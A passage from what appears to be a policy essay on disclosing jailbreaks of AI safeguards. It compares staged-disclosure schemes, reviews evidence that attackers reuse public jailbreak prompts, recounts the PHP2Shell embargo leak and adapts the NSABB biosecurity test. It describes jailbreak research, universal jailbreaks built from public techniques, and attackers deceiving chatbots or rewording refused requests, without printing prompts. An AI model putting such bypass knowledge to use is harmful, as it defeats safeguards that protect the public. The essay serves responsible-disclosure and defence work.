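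The comparison does not justify releasing as much detail about jailbreaks, because Anthropic's policy covers software flaws and a jailbreak transcript may contain weapons information. It also does not mean that every jailbreak should have the same deadline. Anthropic makes exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and agrees a separate timetable with the vendor. It has also let some deadlines slip. In November 2026, several serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still undisclosed, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

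Slow repairs are the hardest case for the narrower agreement. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's wording, a researcher could describe the general weakness after the waiting period even if the jailbreak still worked. Releasing only levels 1 and 2 at that point, and holding level 3 until the developer had made a fix, would be safer. The public would then know that the safeguard had failed and that the developer had not repaired it, which would put pressure on the developer without telling attackers where to look. Any extension would need a stated reason and a new date, because an open-ended one would again keep researchers silent permanently.

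The agreement would also have to define what counts as a fix. The new Fable 5 classifier nearly always stops the reported technique, but a slightly different version of the technique might succeed more often. Another developer's model might also remain vulnerable after the first company has fixed its own. Researchers would therefore need to warn the other developers well before publishing, and the first developer should not be the only one to decide that a jailbreak no longer works.

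A researcher could still say publicly that the company had graded a finding's severity too low, and the company could deny it, but readers would not have the prompts or outputs to judge for themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The company would need senior managers' approval to overrule that expert and would include those decisions in its published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would move the grading to an independent clearinghouse.

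## The case for publishing the finding without the method

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower agreement would let researchers describe a jailbreak at a high level and keep the prompts private. Several institutes and evaluators would make a similar division standard in public reports. Everyone would get levels 1 to 3, but only the affected developer and a few vetted outsiders would get the technique and the transcripts (levels 4 and 5).

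In 2011, NSABB wanted a similar split for the flu papers, with the findings published and the methods withheld. The plan failed because nobody had arranged a way for vetted scientists to get the withheld details. Supporters of partial publication therefore have to explain what happens to the withheld part as well as what the public sees.

### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published guidance along these lines on 8 July 2026, in a series by members of the AAIMES Network. UK AISI describes it as "a case for maximum transparency". The Canadian institute does start from a presumption of openness, and it asks every evaluator to provide at least five things:

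- the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to
- the method, meaning what the evaluators measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

The institute says an evaluator should state whether the test represents an ordinary user or a malicious one, and whether the result comes from a single try or hundreds of rewordings of the same question. If an AI model graded the answers, readers need to know which version, what prompt it received and how many of its grades people checked. They also need to know when the test questions were written, in which languages, and whether they are public.

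The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out conflicts of interest, the evaluators' backgrounds, and how much access the evaluators had to the model.

The institute then lists what evaluators should withhold. They should keep test datasets private if these contain dangerous material, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons, but explain how they built and checked them, and could add invented examples. They should also withhold insights from adversarial testing that would help attackers, because publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Finally, they should hold back a large part of any test set,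 mainly to protect the test rather than to prevent misuse, since future models may train on published questions and then score well from memory.

How much an evaluator shares should depend on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result at minimal risk. Governments, independent oversight bodies and other trusted groups can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities, to fix their systems.

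For a jailbreak report, this roughly means publishing levels 1 and 2 and a cautious version of level 3, because the institute wants public descriptions that do not let readers infer the technique. But the institute also tells evaluators to withhold any feature of the metrics, protocol or test sets that could help a malicious user. Read literally, that could cover level 2, and a developer could cite it to suppress an embarrassing figure such as FAR.AI's $24 estimate for Grok 4.5. The presumption of openness counts against this reading, but the institute offers no test for borderline cases.

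It also sets no date for releasing withheld material and does not ask evaluators to mark what they have left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions, which would take little effort. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusual freedom in writing its Frontier Risk Report because four developers gave it non-public information without requiring approval of the text. Yet the published version omits some supporting context without marking each gap, so readers cannot tell which conclusions rest on missing evidence.

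The guidance is a blog post by one institute. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document the whole network issued the same month, explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing. The network may cover such testing later, but its members do not yet have a shared standard for reporting a jailbreak.

### STREAM and its rule for missing details

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more exacting scheme in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It left red-teaming out of this first version and warned that meeting the criteria would not be enough for a red-team report, although many of them would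 still apply.

STREAM's most useful idea for jailbreak reports is that a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues call this statement an attestation. The developer must state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full marks, it must also say how hard they tried, for example by giving the hours spent. It may leave out the bypass methods if at least one third party has them.

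The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, has a reporting scheme for biological safety tests, including red-teaming. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into a public tier, a tier for trusted networks and a private tier.

| | AAIMES Network guidance | McCaslin and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers red-teaming | Yes | No, benchmarks only | Yes, in biology |
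| Who gets bypass methods | The developer and trusted bodies | At least one third party | The developer and others who need them for a decision |
| Outside check on withheld details | Not required | An attestation in the report | Not required |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators must disclose them | No separate criterion | Not on its list |
| When secrecy ends | Not stated | Not stated | After a fix or a preset time, such as 12 months |

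The forum is the most cautious of the three. If a test reveals a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the forum would keep even the model's name out of the public report, so the report would barely reach level 1. One passage exempts models already released to the public, since outside experts could then help, but a later passage repeats the restriction without the exemption.

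The forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, developers might publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit hazards, but the public would get much less evidence about alarming results than about reassuring ones.

Many omissions have nothing to do with hazards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three authors had helped to write. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how testers drew out the model's best performance.

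One case shows how much a harmless detail can matter. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder format, which the test's makers recommended only after OpenAI's report came out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained that it might hide a difference between the models. No attacker could use that explanation, and without it a reader would think the newer model had not improved.

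Example questions are more sensitive, but Reed and colleagues think developers can usually redact them and still tell readers what they need to know. STREAM's sample text blacks out the dangerous content and gives the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test.

McCaslin and colleagues intended to update STREAM. None of the 2026 proposals is a second version, but several add guidance relevant to red-team reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers safeguard tests and asks evaluators to report the attack budget, the general strategy and their checks for misleading results, subject to security concerns. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) pairs a public summary, which may be redacted, with a technical annex that includes prompts and scoring criteria and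 would help other developers and auditors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how evaluators weighed openness against misuse and whether any results were withheld because of legal or strategic constraints.

### What each reader can do with each level

Suppose the bookshop from the five-level scale repairs its chatbot and invites testers back. The testers make 200 attempts to get the chatbot to reveal the ending of a novel and succeed 30 times. The table shows what different readers could do with the testers' report.

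| Level | The public | Policy-makers | Other developers | The affected developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards failed | Learn that there is a problem | Ask the company what it is doing | Know which area to test | Starts looking for the fault |
| 2. Test design and rates | Judge how often the safeguard failed | Judge how much effort an attack takes | Run a comparable test with their own attacks | Decides how urgent the repair is |
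| 3. General weakness | Ask whether the company repaired the right part | Ask whether other products share the weakness | Inspect the same part of their systems | Narrows its search |
| 4. Specific technique | Repeat the attack, for good or ill | Have their own testers repeat it | Try the attack on their own systems | Reproduces the fault and begins a repair |
| 5. Prompts and outputs | Check the grading, or copy the prompts | Have experts judge how dangerous the answers are | Build automatic tests | Confirms the exact failure and tests the fix |

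At level 1, readers learn only that testers got the chatbot to reveal endings. The testers might have succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts or in 199.

Level 2 gives a rate of 15%, but another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the success rate (0.15), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 11% to 21%. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A rival chatbot that failed 40 times in 200 would have an interval of about 15% to 26%, so readers should not yet conclude that the rival is weaker.

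The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. That may be reasonable if the testers tried 200 different novels once each. But if they tried 20 novels ten times each, attempts on the same novel probably resemble each other, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Readers also need to know whether it helps to try again. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. But if the chatbot always gives away certain endings and always protects the rest, trying again doesn't help. The testers can settle this by reporting repeated attempts on the same novels. They can also report cost, as OpenAI recommends. At $2 an attempt, each success cost about $13, which may be more useful than the 15% rate for judging who could afford the attack.

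The interval covers only chance variation in this test. Other testers might do much better or worse, partly because of their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then reports 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the AI attackers' instructions varied. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The study concludes that results reported without the testers' instructions are "uninterpretable". That is too strong for a report that only needs to show a safeguard can fail, but it is fair for one that ranks several models.

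Testers cannot always publish their instructions, because these can contain attack strategies. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest at least describing features such as their length, whether they include examples and how precisely they name the target. The bookshop's testers could write that they worked from a one-page brief with two examples and no definition of an "ending". Readers would then learn a good deal about the 15% without learning anything about the method.

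At level 3, readers learn that the fault lies in the filter that checks customers' questions. They can ask whether the bookshop has repaired it, and other shops that bought the same filter know to check theirs. Readers must still take the diagnosis on trust, though an attestation would reduce how much trust they need. If an outside reviewer read all 30 replies and agreed that 28 revealed the ending, readers would know that the corrected rate is 14% without seeing the prompts.

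### Where defenders lose out

Withholding the method from the public costs the affected developer nothing if the developer receives the full report. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the American and British institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. But researchers do not always send the report. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withheld the successful prompts and told none of the companies before publication. He reasoned that the general weaknesses were already widely known and that he had found no new technical flaw. The companies therefore had the same incomplete account as everyone else. The exact prompts could have saved the companies work even if the weaknesses were familiar, and sending them privately would have carried little risk.

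Other developers probably lose the most. At Level 3, they learn where to look but cannot run the attack on their own models. A large developer may get the details through the Frontier Model Forum or a government institute. An academic group, a small developer or a firm that sells filters may not belong to any trusted network. Any of them could miss the kind of gap that Fang and colleagues found because they lack the right attack to test with.

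Independent critics can still catch faults in the test design, such as an uneven number of tries, but they can't check the grading themselves. A reviewer's attestation partly makes up for that if the reviewer is free to disagree. Publishing separately is one way to protect that freedom. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, has published reports independently of the developers on models it tested before launch.

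Policy-makers cannot judge a jailbreak's severity from its success rate, which does not show whether the answers gave anyone uplift. That was the central question in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Most officials could not answer that question from raw transcripts either. They need an expert to read the outputs and compare them with what other models and public sources already provide. The expert's conclusion can usually go in the public report.

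### Releasing details after a delay

Some of these losses can be temporary. A possible model is Anthropic's timetable for software flaws, which sets targets of 30 and 45 days and leaves a further 30 days between a patch and the full technical details.

Anthropic can lengthen or shorten the disclosure timetable under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It may allow 14 more days if the software's maintainer is making progress and asks for them. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose after seven days, but may extend that by another seven. It may also shorten the wait after a patch if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack.

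Researchers could adapt the two stages to jailbreaks by publishing a limited account first and the technique some time after a fix. The 30-day wait after a patch would need a different justification, because users of a hosted model have no patch to install. Its purpose would be to give other developers time to test and repair their models. Downloaded models are a harder case, because the developer cannot force anyone to install a safer version.

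The Frontier Model Forum's 12 months is much longer, but the forum gives it only as an example, and for biological risks, where a mistake could do more harm. A year is a long time for a model to stay in use, so a technique published after that long might be mostly of historical interest, unless newer models share the weakness.

Level 4 material can have a release date, but hazardous passages at level 5 may have to stay private indefinitely because no repair makes them safe.

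### Why "available on request" often fails

Researchers who withhold their prompts often offer them to anyone with a good reason to ask. Owiredu-Ashley invites researchers who want to replicate his work to contact him directly and offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers". He does not explain in his disclosure statement who verifies them or how long a reply should take. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) is more restrictive. He publishes a description of the tests, sanitised prompts, scoring rules and notes on the redactions. He shares the full transcripts only with affected companies and, in confidence, with reviewers at scientific venues. Outside those channels, access is "not automatically granted or advertised".

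Both men work independently, and one person is not a reliable keeper of files that others may need. He may change his email address, lose the files or have no way to check a stranger's identity. He also has a reason to put off anyone who doubts his results. Other scientists could not get the botulinum sequence from Arnon, even though he had the backing of a state health department.

It is better for someone other than the author to decide who gets access, as in the IBBIS scheme for biological data. Whoever holds the material should publish the criteria for access, answer requests within a fixed time and explain refusals. They should also publish how many requests they receive and approve, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the offer of access is genuine.

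Not all approved readers need the complete record. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses what companies might share with outside evaluators. Full transcripts would help evaluators catch wrong methods and misleading results, but they could misuse or leak hazardous details. Companies could redact whatever is not central to the result. For instance, someone checking a jailbreak's success rate may need the prompts and enough of each answer to grade it, but not every step of a weapon recipe.

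An attestation avoids part of the problem, because a reviewer does the check before publication and readers do not have to apply for access. It cannot fully replace access, because a single reviewer may miss an error and someone with a new question a year later will still need the record.

### Proving that the record has not changed

An author who keeps the record private for a year can use a cryptographic commitment to show readers that it has not been altered. The author adds a long random number to the record and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string called a digest. The author then prints the digest in the report and keeps the record and the number secret.

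Anyone who later receives the record and the random number can recompute the digest. If it matches the published one, the record is the same one the author had at publication, because changing even a comma would produce a different digest and nobody has a practical way to construct another file that matches. The digest does not reveal the record. Prompts can be short, so without the random number someone could hash likely guesses until one matched.

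The bookshop's testers could publish 200 digests, one for each attempt. An auditor could then choose ten of the 30 claimed successes at random and ask to see only those. If the testers had invented ten of the 30, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one fake. If they had invented three, the chance would be about 72%. The auditor would still have to recognise a fake, perhaps by running the prompt again.

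A commitment does not show that the original record was honest. Testers could invent transcripts before they calculate the digests, or make 400 attempts and record only the best 200. They can make such selective recording harder by publishing a digest of the test plan before they start. *Evaluation Cards* lists digests of unpublished plans among the mechanisms that evaluators should report.

Schwarz writes that he can give reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment to his restricted archive. Printing that digest in the paper would have no downside and would let anyone who later gains access check that the archive has not changed.

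### How much a general description gives away

The most direct objection to this position is that an expert may need only a hint. The flu researchers who met in Geneva said much the same about the redacted papers, and the objection could also apply to level 3. Schwarz replaced sensitive specifics in the models' outputs with neutral placeholders but kept the order of the steps, so a skilled reader might be able to fill in some of the gaps.

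The objection is partly right. Still, as with the flu papers, redaction hinders people who could copy a method but couldn't work out missing steps. AI tools can help such people, as Fang and colleagues' agents showed, but those agents worked from papers that described each technique at length. Their success is weak evidence of what someone could do with one sentence naming a faulty filter.

Authors can also choose how generally to describe a weakness. Naming the component that failed reveals less than naming the kind of input it misses. Naming the class of weakness tells attackers little if researchers have already described that class in print, but even a vague description of a new kind of weakness could save them days of work.

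A developer or institute could test this before publication by giving the draft to several skilled testers who have not seen the full report, asking them to find the jailbreak, and comparing their times with those of a similar group working without the draft. If the draft cut the typical search from 20 hours to two, the first public version should stop at level 2, and level 3 should wait for the fix. If it made no clear difference, the hint would be a poor reason to keep other developers from learning where to look. Testers differ a lot, so a small trial could miss a moderate effect. The test would be worth the effort only for jailbreaks that give access to seriously dangerous help.

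## Whether attackers and defenders use published detail

Timing skilled testers with and without a hint would show how much the hint helps, but not whether real attackers read red-team reports. The case for secrecy depends on some of them doing so. Supporters of full publication often assume that attackers already know the methods.

There is fair evidence that attackers try published jailbreaks, but less on whether the jailbreaks work for them and almost none on what they would have done otherwise. An attacker may try a published jailbreak and fail. Even if it works, publication made no difference if the attacker could easily have found another way in.

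### Attackers who copied public prompts

The clearest evidence comes from Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), a study of how government-backed hackers and propaganda operations had used the company's Gemini chatbot. It describes the jailbreak attempts as "basic and based on publicly available prompts", and Computer Weekly reported that there were only a "handful". In one case, a government-backed group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added its own coding requests. Gemini completed a simple conversion task but refused the more harmful requests, and the group gave up.

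So some attackers do copy what they find online. But a company can recognise a well-known prompt much more easily than a private one, so these reports probably overstate how much attackers rely on public material. Google was also judging its own safeguards when it called the attempts unsuccessful.

Later reports describe attackers who did not need a published jailbreak. In November 2025 Google reported that some attackers used false pretexts to get restricted information and others turned to underground markets for AI tools. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed the same month, the attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT directly for malware. ChatGPT refused, and they asked instead for ordinary code that had both innocent and criminal uses.

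Google's November report includes one published bypass seen in real operations, though it targeted a different kind of system. FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program for controlling hacked computers, contains prompts meant to get it past security tools that use language models. Attackers will evidently reuse a bypass when it comes with a tool they already want.

By May 2026, attackers had moved from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale application", according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The few failed attempts in the January 2025 report are therefore a poor guide to how many people copy jailbreaks now.

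The evidence on terrorists is weaker. Besides the reports of Boko Haram's jailbreak training, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention former members willing to use chemical or biological weapons and Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. They do not say where Boko Haram or the cybercriminals learned their techniques, or how well the techniques worked. The Boko Haram case would support secrecy if the trainers copied their techniques from public posts, but it would show that secrecy has limits if they developed them by trial and error.

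### Whether the published prompts worked

For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

That result is awkward for both sides. Those prompts were public for months, so anyone could have copied them, which is what supporters of secrecy fear. But that exposure had not led to an effective fix. The study does not show how many people who shared prompts meant harm, and many were probably hobbyists.

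Those models are now obsolete, and whether public techniques still work depends on the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI, in its 2026 research, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This is good evidence that a capable person can still build a jailbreak from published techniques, but weaker evidence that copying a whole published prompt would work, because FAR.AI had to search for combinations that worked.

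### What attackers would have done without publication

A published jailbreak can save an attacker at most the cost of finding one. By FAR.AI's estimates, publishing a working prompt would save a determined attacker only $24 for Grok 4.5 but more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both estimates are based on FAR.AI's tools and skills, so an amateur would probably save more.

This suggests that detail is most dangerous when safeguards are strongest, so the same level of detail might be acceptable for one model and not for another. It also means that developers with weak safeguards have the least justification for asking researchers to withhold detail.

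However, the $24 figure is low partly because earlier researchers published the parts that FAR.AI combined. Each paper made little difference by itself, but together they made jailbreaking cheap. An author who asks only whether attackers could manage without their report will nearly always conclude that it is safe to publish. Nobody has measured the combined effect, and withholding new papers would not undo it for techniques that are already public.

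### What defenders did with the detail

The best-documented repairs, to DALL-E 2 and Claude Fable 5, followed private reports, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed the method to be public. These cases may not be typical, because developers choose which repairs to announce.

There are no public figures on how long each developer usually takes to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and that the public and policy-makers can't see how quickly they respond. They want an independent clearinghouse to publish each model's time to fix, along with how often researchers find jailbreaks and how severe they are. Without such figures, nobody can say whether a 30-day embargo would be generous or too short.

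Developers can improve defences quickly when they have the prompts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences that learn from a few observed jailbreaks. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. This was a laboratory test, and a deployed system must also avoid blocking harmless requests. Even so, it shows how useful a single level 5 example can be to whoever maintains the safeguards.

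Other developers have benefited from published prompts too. Meta built the training data for Llama Guard, a filter it released in 2023, partly from harmful requests that Anthropic had published with its red-teaming work. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched public logs of chatbot conversations and found about 5,700 groups of jailbreak tactics. They used these to create 262,000 training examples and released them publicly.

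These two projects are the strongest evidence that publishing exact prompts helps defenders who lack privileged access. Both relied on large collections rather than news of a single new jailbreak, so a delay of a few months before release would have hindered them little. There are no public figures on whether developers gain as much from sharing jailbreaks privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

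### What studies of software flaws measured

Researchers have measured attacks on software flaws far better than attacks on AI safeguards. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Secrecy protected those early attacks for 312 days on average, but after disclosure the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

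Both sides can cite this study. Supporters of full disclosure can point out that a few attackers may know a method long before the public does, and opponents can point out that many more start using it once it is public. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it cannot show how often a flaw stays unused because nobody publishes it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. Patching a previously unknown flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, probably because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack people who have not installed it.

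Neither study isolates the effect of publishing working exploit code, the closest equivalent to a level 5 jailbreak report. *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed. This is a correlation, and the true effect of the code is probably smaller, because serious flaws in popular software attract both researchers who write such code and criminals who would have attacked anyway.

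### The PHP leak of October 2026

Word of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, got out before the fix. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, found the flaws in August 2026 and told PHP's maintainers privately. The flaws could let an outsider take over a server without logging in.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the embargo failed. On 20 October an anonymous post on the Hacker News forum revealed the problem. The post soon came down, but screenshots had already spread and a security company confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought its release forward by a day and published the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

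The leak was accurate about the severity of the flaws but wrong about much of the rest. The most repeated stopgap protected against only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the measure that the maintainers' private advisory recommended first for the other. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they waited for the fix.

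Several companies recorded attacks before and after the fix. Amazon and the security firms OffSeq and GreyNoise use decoy servers, which exist only to attract attackers, while Cloudflare filters traffic for real websites. The table combines the Amazon and Cloudflare figures that Poireault collected with figures from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

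| Observer | Before the leak | Between the leak and the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One attempt, on 17 October | Several attempts, starting about 12 hours before the fix | Attempts using newly published exploit code within hours |
| Cloudflare | No figure given | Thousands of attempts in the last 10 hours | Tens of thousands within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, then millions |
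| OffSeq | No requests with the telltale sign of an attack in six weeks | Some requests that may have been related | First request with the telltale sign after about two hours |
| GreyNoise | No count | First related activity about five hours before the fix | 209,276 attempts by 28 October, two of them successful |

Amazon's record from 17 October means that somebody may have known the method three days before the leak. Amazon could not tell whether that person found it independently or learned it from someone inside the embargo. The six quiet weeks on OffSeq's decoys suggest that few attackers were using the method, although OffSeq runs only a small number of decoys. For this flaw, the claim that attackers already knew the method was true of very few people at most.

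The later surge does not show which detail attackers used, because the fix, the official announcement and heavy news coverage arrived together, and researchers posted working exploit code within hours. Cloudflare's count rose sharply within the first 45 minutes, so that rise probably did not depend entirely on code that appeared later. Some of the traffic may have come from people checking whether their own servers were safe.

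The number of attempts is also a poor measure of harm. GreyNoise recorded 209,276 attempts against its decoy servers but confirmed only two successes, both from the same address. It confirmed the first on 28 October, more than six days after the fix. These figures don't give the success rate against ordinary websites, because decoys differ from real servers. But most of the people trying could not make the attack work on those decoys, even with exploit code in circulation.

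Reports of actual victims should be read with care. The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) that Palo Alto Networks first said attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, then withdrew that conclusion because it could not confirm how they had got in. Three days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

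Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the outcome alone, because the reaction may have prevented the harm. Cloudflare had switched on protections for its customers before the official announcement (Cloudflare, 2026), and many organisations hurried to install the fix.

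Events in the months before the leak support a different part of the argument for detail. Whittaker writes that researchers had noticed related bugs in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. After Calif and its partners built a working exploit, the maintainers produced a fix in eight weeks, even though it changed 390 files. This fits Schneier's complaint that vendors dismiss flaws as theoretical, although the proof that persuaded the maintainers was private.

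In 2004, Stefan Esser withheld his exploit for an earlier PHP flaw he had discovered because he thought the flaw too serious, and two commercial firms eventually built their own, according to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*. Withholding the code did not stop skilled specialists, but the firms also kept their exploits private, so less skilled attackers had none of the three to copy.

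Each website owner has to install the PHP fix, and versions 8.1 and earlier will never receive an official one, so attackers still had plenty of targets after 21 October. The developer of a hosted AI model can block a jailbreak for all its users, so the surge after the PHP fix overstates the danger of publishing a jailbreak that the developer has already blocked. Models that people download are more like PHP. The surge may understate the danger of publishing a jailbreak that still works, because anyone can paste a prompt, while most of the PHP attackers apparently couldn't get the exploit to run.

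### Data that would settle the question

AI developers are better placed than software companies to measure whether attackers use published detail, because every prompt to a hosted model passes through their servers. When someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer could search its stored conversations from the weeks before and after for that technique. It should count accounts rather than prompts, since one hobbyist can send thousands of prompts.

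A rise after publication would not be enough, because jailbreaking might have become more popular generally. The developer would need to compare published jailbreaks with similar ones that researchers reported privately. Suppose the average published jailbreak went from 3 accounts a week to 45, while the average private one went from 3 to 9. The estimated effect of publication would be:

(45 − 3) − (9 − 3) = 36 extra accounts a week

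This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also doesn't measure harm. Of those 36 accounts, perhaps 10 made harmful requests and 4 received useful answers. If 3 of those 4 had already obtained similar help with other jailbreaks, publication made a difference to one account a week. It would be much more worrying if all 4 had failed in every previous attempt.

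Jailbreaks whose details researchers publish might not be comparable to those whose details they withhold, because researchers may choose to publish the less dangerous ones. A developer could avoid this problem for low-risk jailbreaks by randomly choosing which details researchers publish immediately and which they publish 60 days later. If the developer fixed the jailbreaks first, the trial would be safer, but it would show only how many people tried them on a system where they no longer worked. Other developers would have to check their own logs to see whether anyone had used the jailbreaks successfully on their systems.

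Even good logs would miss some attackers, who can reword a prompt until a search no longer finds it, open several accounts, or run a model on their own computer. Companies also delete old conversations, so a developer that wants a baseline has to plan the measurement before publication. Developers could publish the resulting counts without giving attackers anything to copy, because the counts would contain no prompts or harmful answers.

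## How far the biosecurity test fits AI safeguards

Until developers publish such counts, researchers must decide what to release without knowing who would use it. The US biosecurity board, NSABB, had the same difficulty with two papers on H5N1 flu. In November 2012, eight months after voting on them, it described the test it had used. The board admitted that answers to the test's questions depend on "informed but subjective judgments", and its members had split 12 to 6 over one paper. But the questions are specific, and most of them make sense for jailbreaks too.

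### The board's test

Reviewers start with the risks. They ask whether someone could directly misuse the information, whether it exposes a weakness in public preparedness, how soon harm could follow, and whether the public might misunderstand it. They then pause to consider whether this is one of the very rare cases in which no benefit could justify release. According to NSABB, that could be so if the research tells bad actors enough to pose a threat that:

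- would cause substantial harm
- puts large populations at risk
- requires little or no additional information
- has no countermeasures, or only inadequate ones
- requires only readily available materials
- requires little expertise or technology
- could become real immediately or in the near future

The board did not say whether all seven conditions must hold before researchers withhold a finding, but the list reads as if they must.

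In every other case, reviewers assess the benefits and then choose how to communicate the work. They can redact content or add to it, for example with an account of the safety measures. They can also change the timing, usually with an embargo, or limit distribution through some form of controlled access. The five-level scale describes only content, so two reports at level 4 can carry very different risks if one comes out a year after the other or goes to only twenty people.

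The board also listed four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify one of these changes: the work produces a virus that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, and so could do substantial harm; the harm could come in the near term; countermeasures are missing, weak or in short supply; and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills, technology and materials. These attributes largely overlap with the seven conditions, but the board treated them more flexibly. It thought a study with only some of them might still justify a change, perhaps a smaller one, and that a grave enough risk under the first could outweigh doubts about the rest.

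Only the first attribute is specifically about viruses. The equivalent for a jailbreak is that it gives people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack.

### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose testers find two jailbreaks. The first works on a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers. It gets the model to point out one common type of software bug, which free tools can already find. The developer can block this jailbreak within days.

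The second jailbreak works on an open-weight model, which means the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. The jailbreak produces expert-level help with attacks on the computers that control power and water supplies, and no other available tool gives comparable help.

The table applies the seven conditions to a report that prints the exact prompts and outputs (level 5).

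| Condition | Narrow bypass of the hosted model | Expert-level bypass of the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
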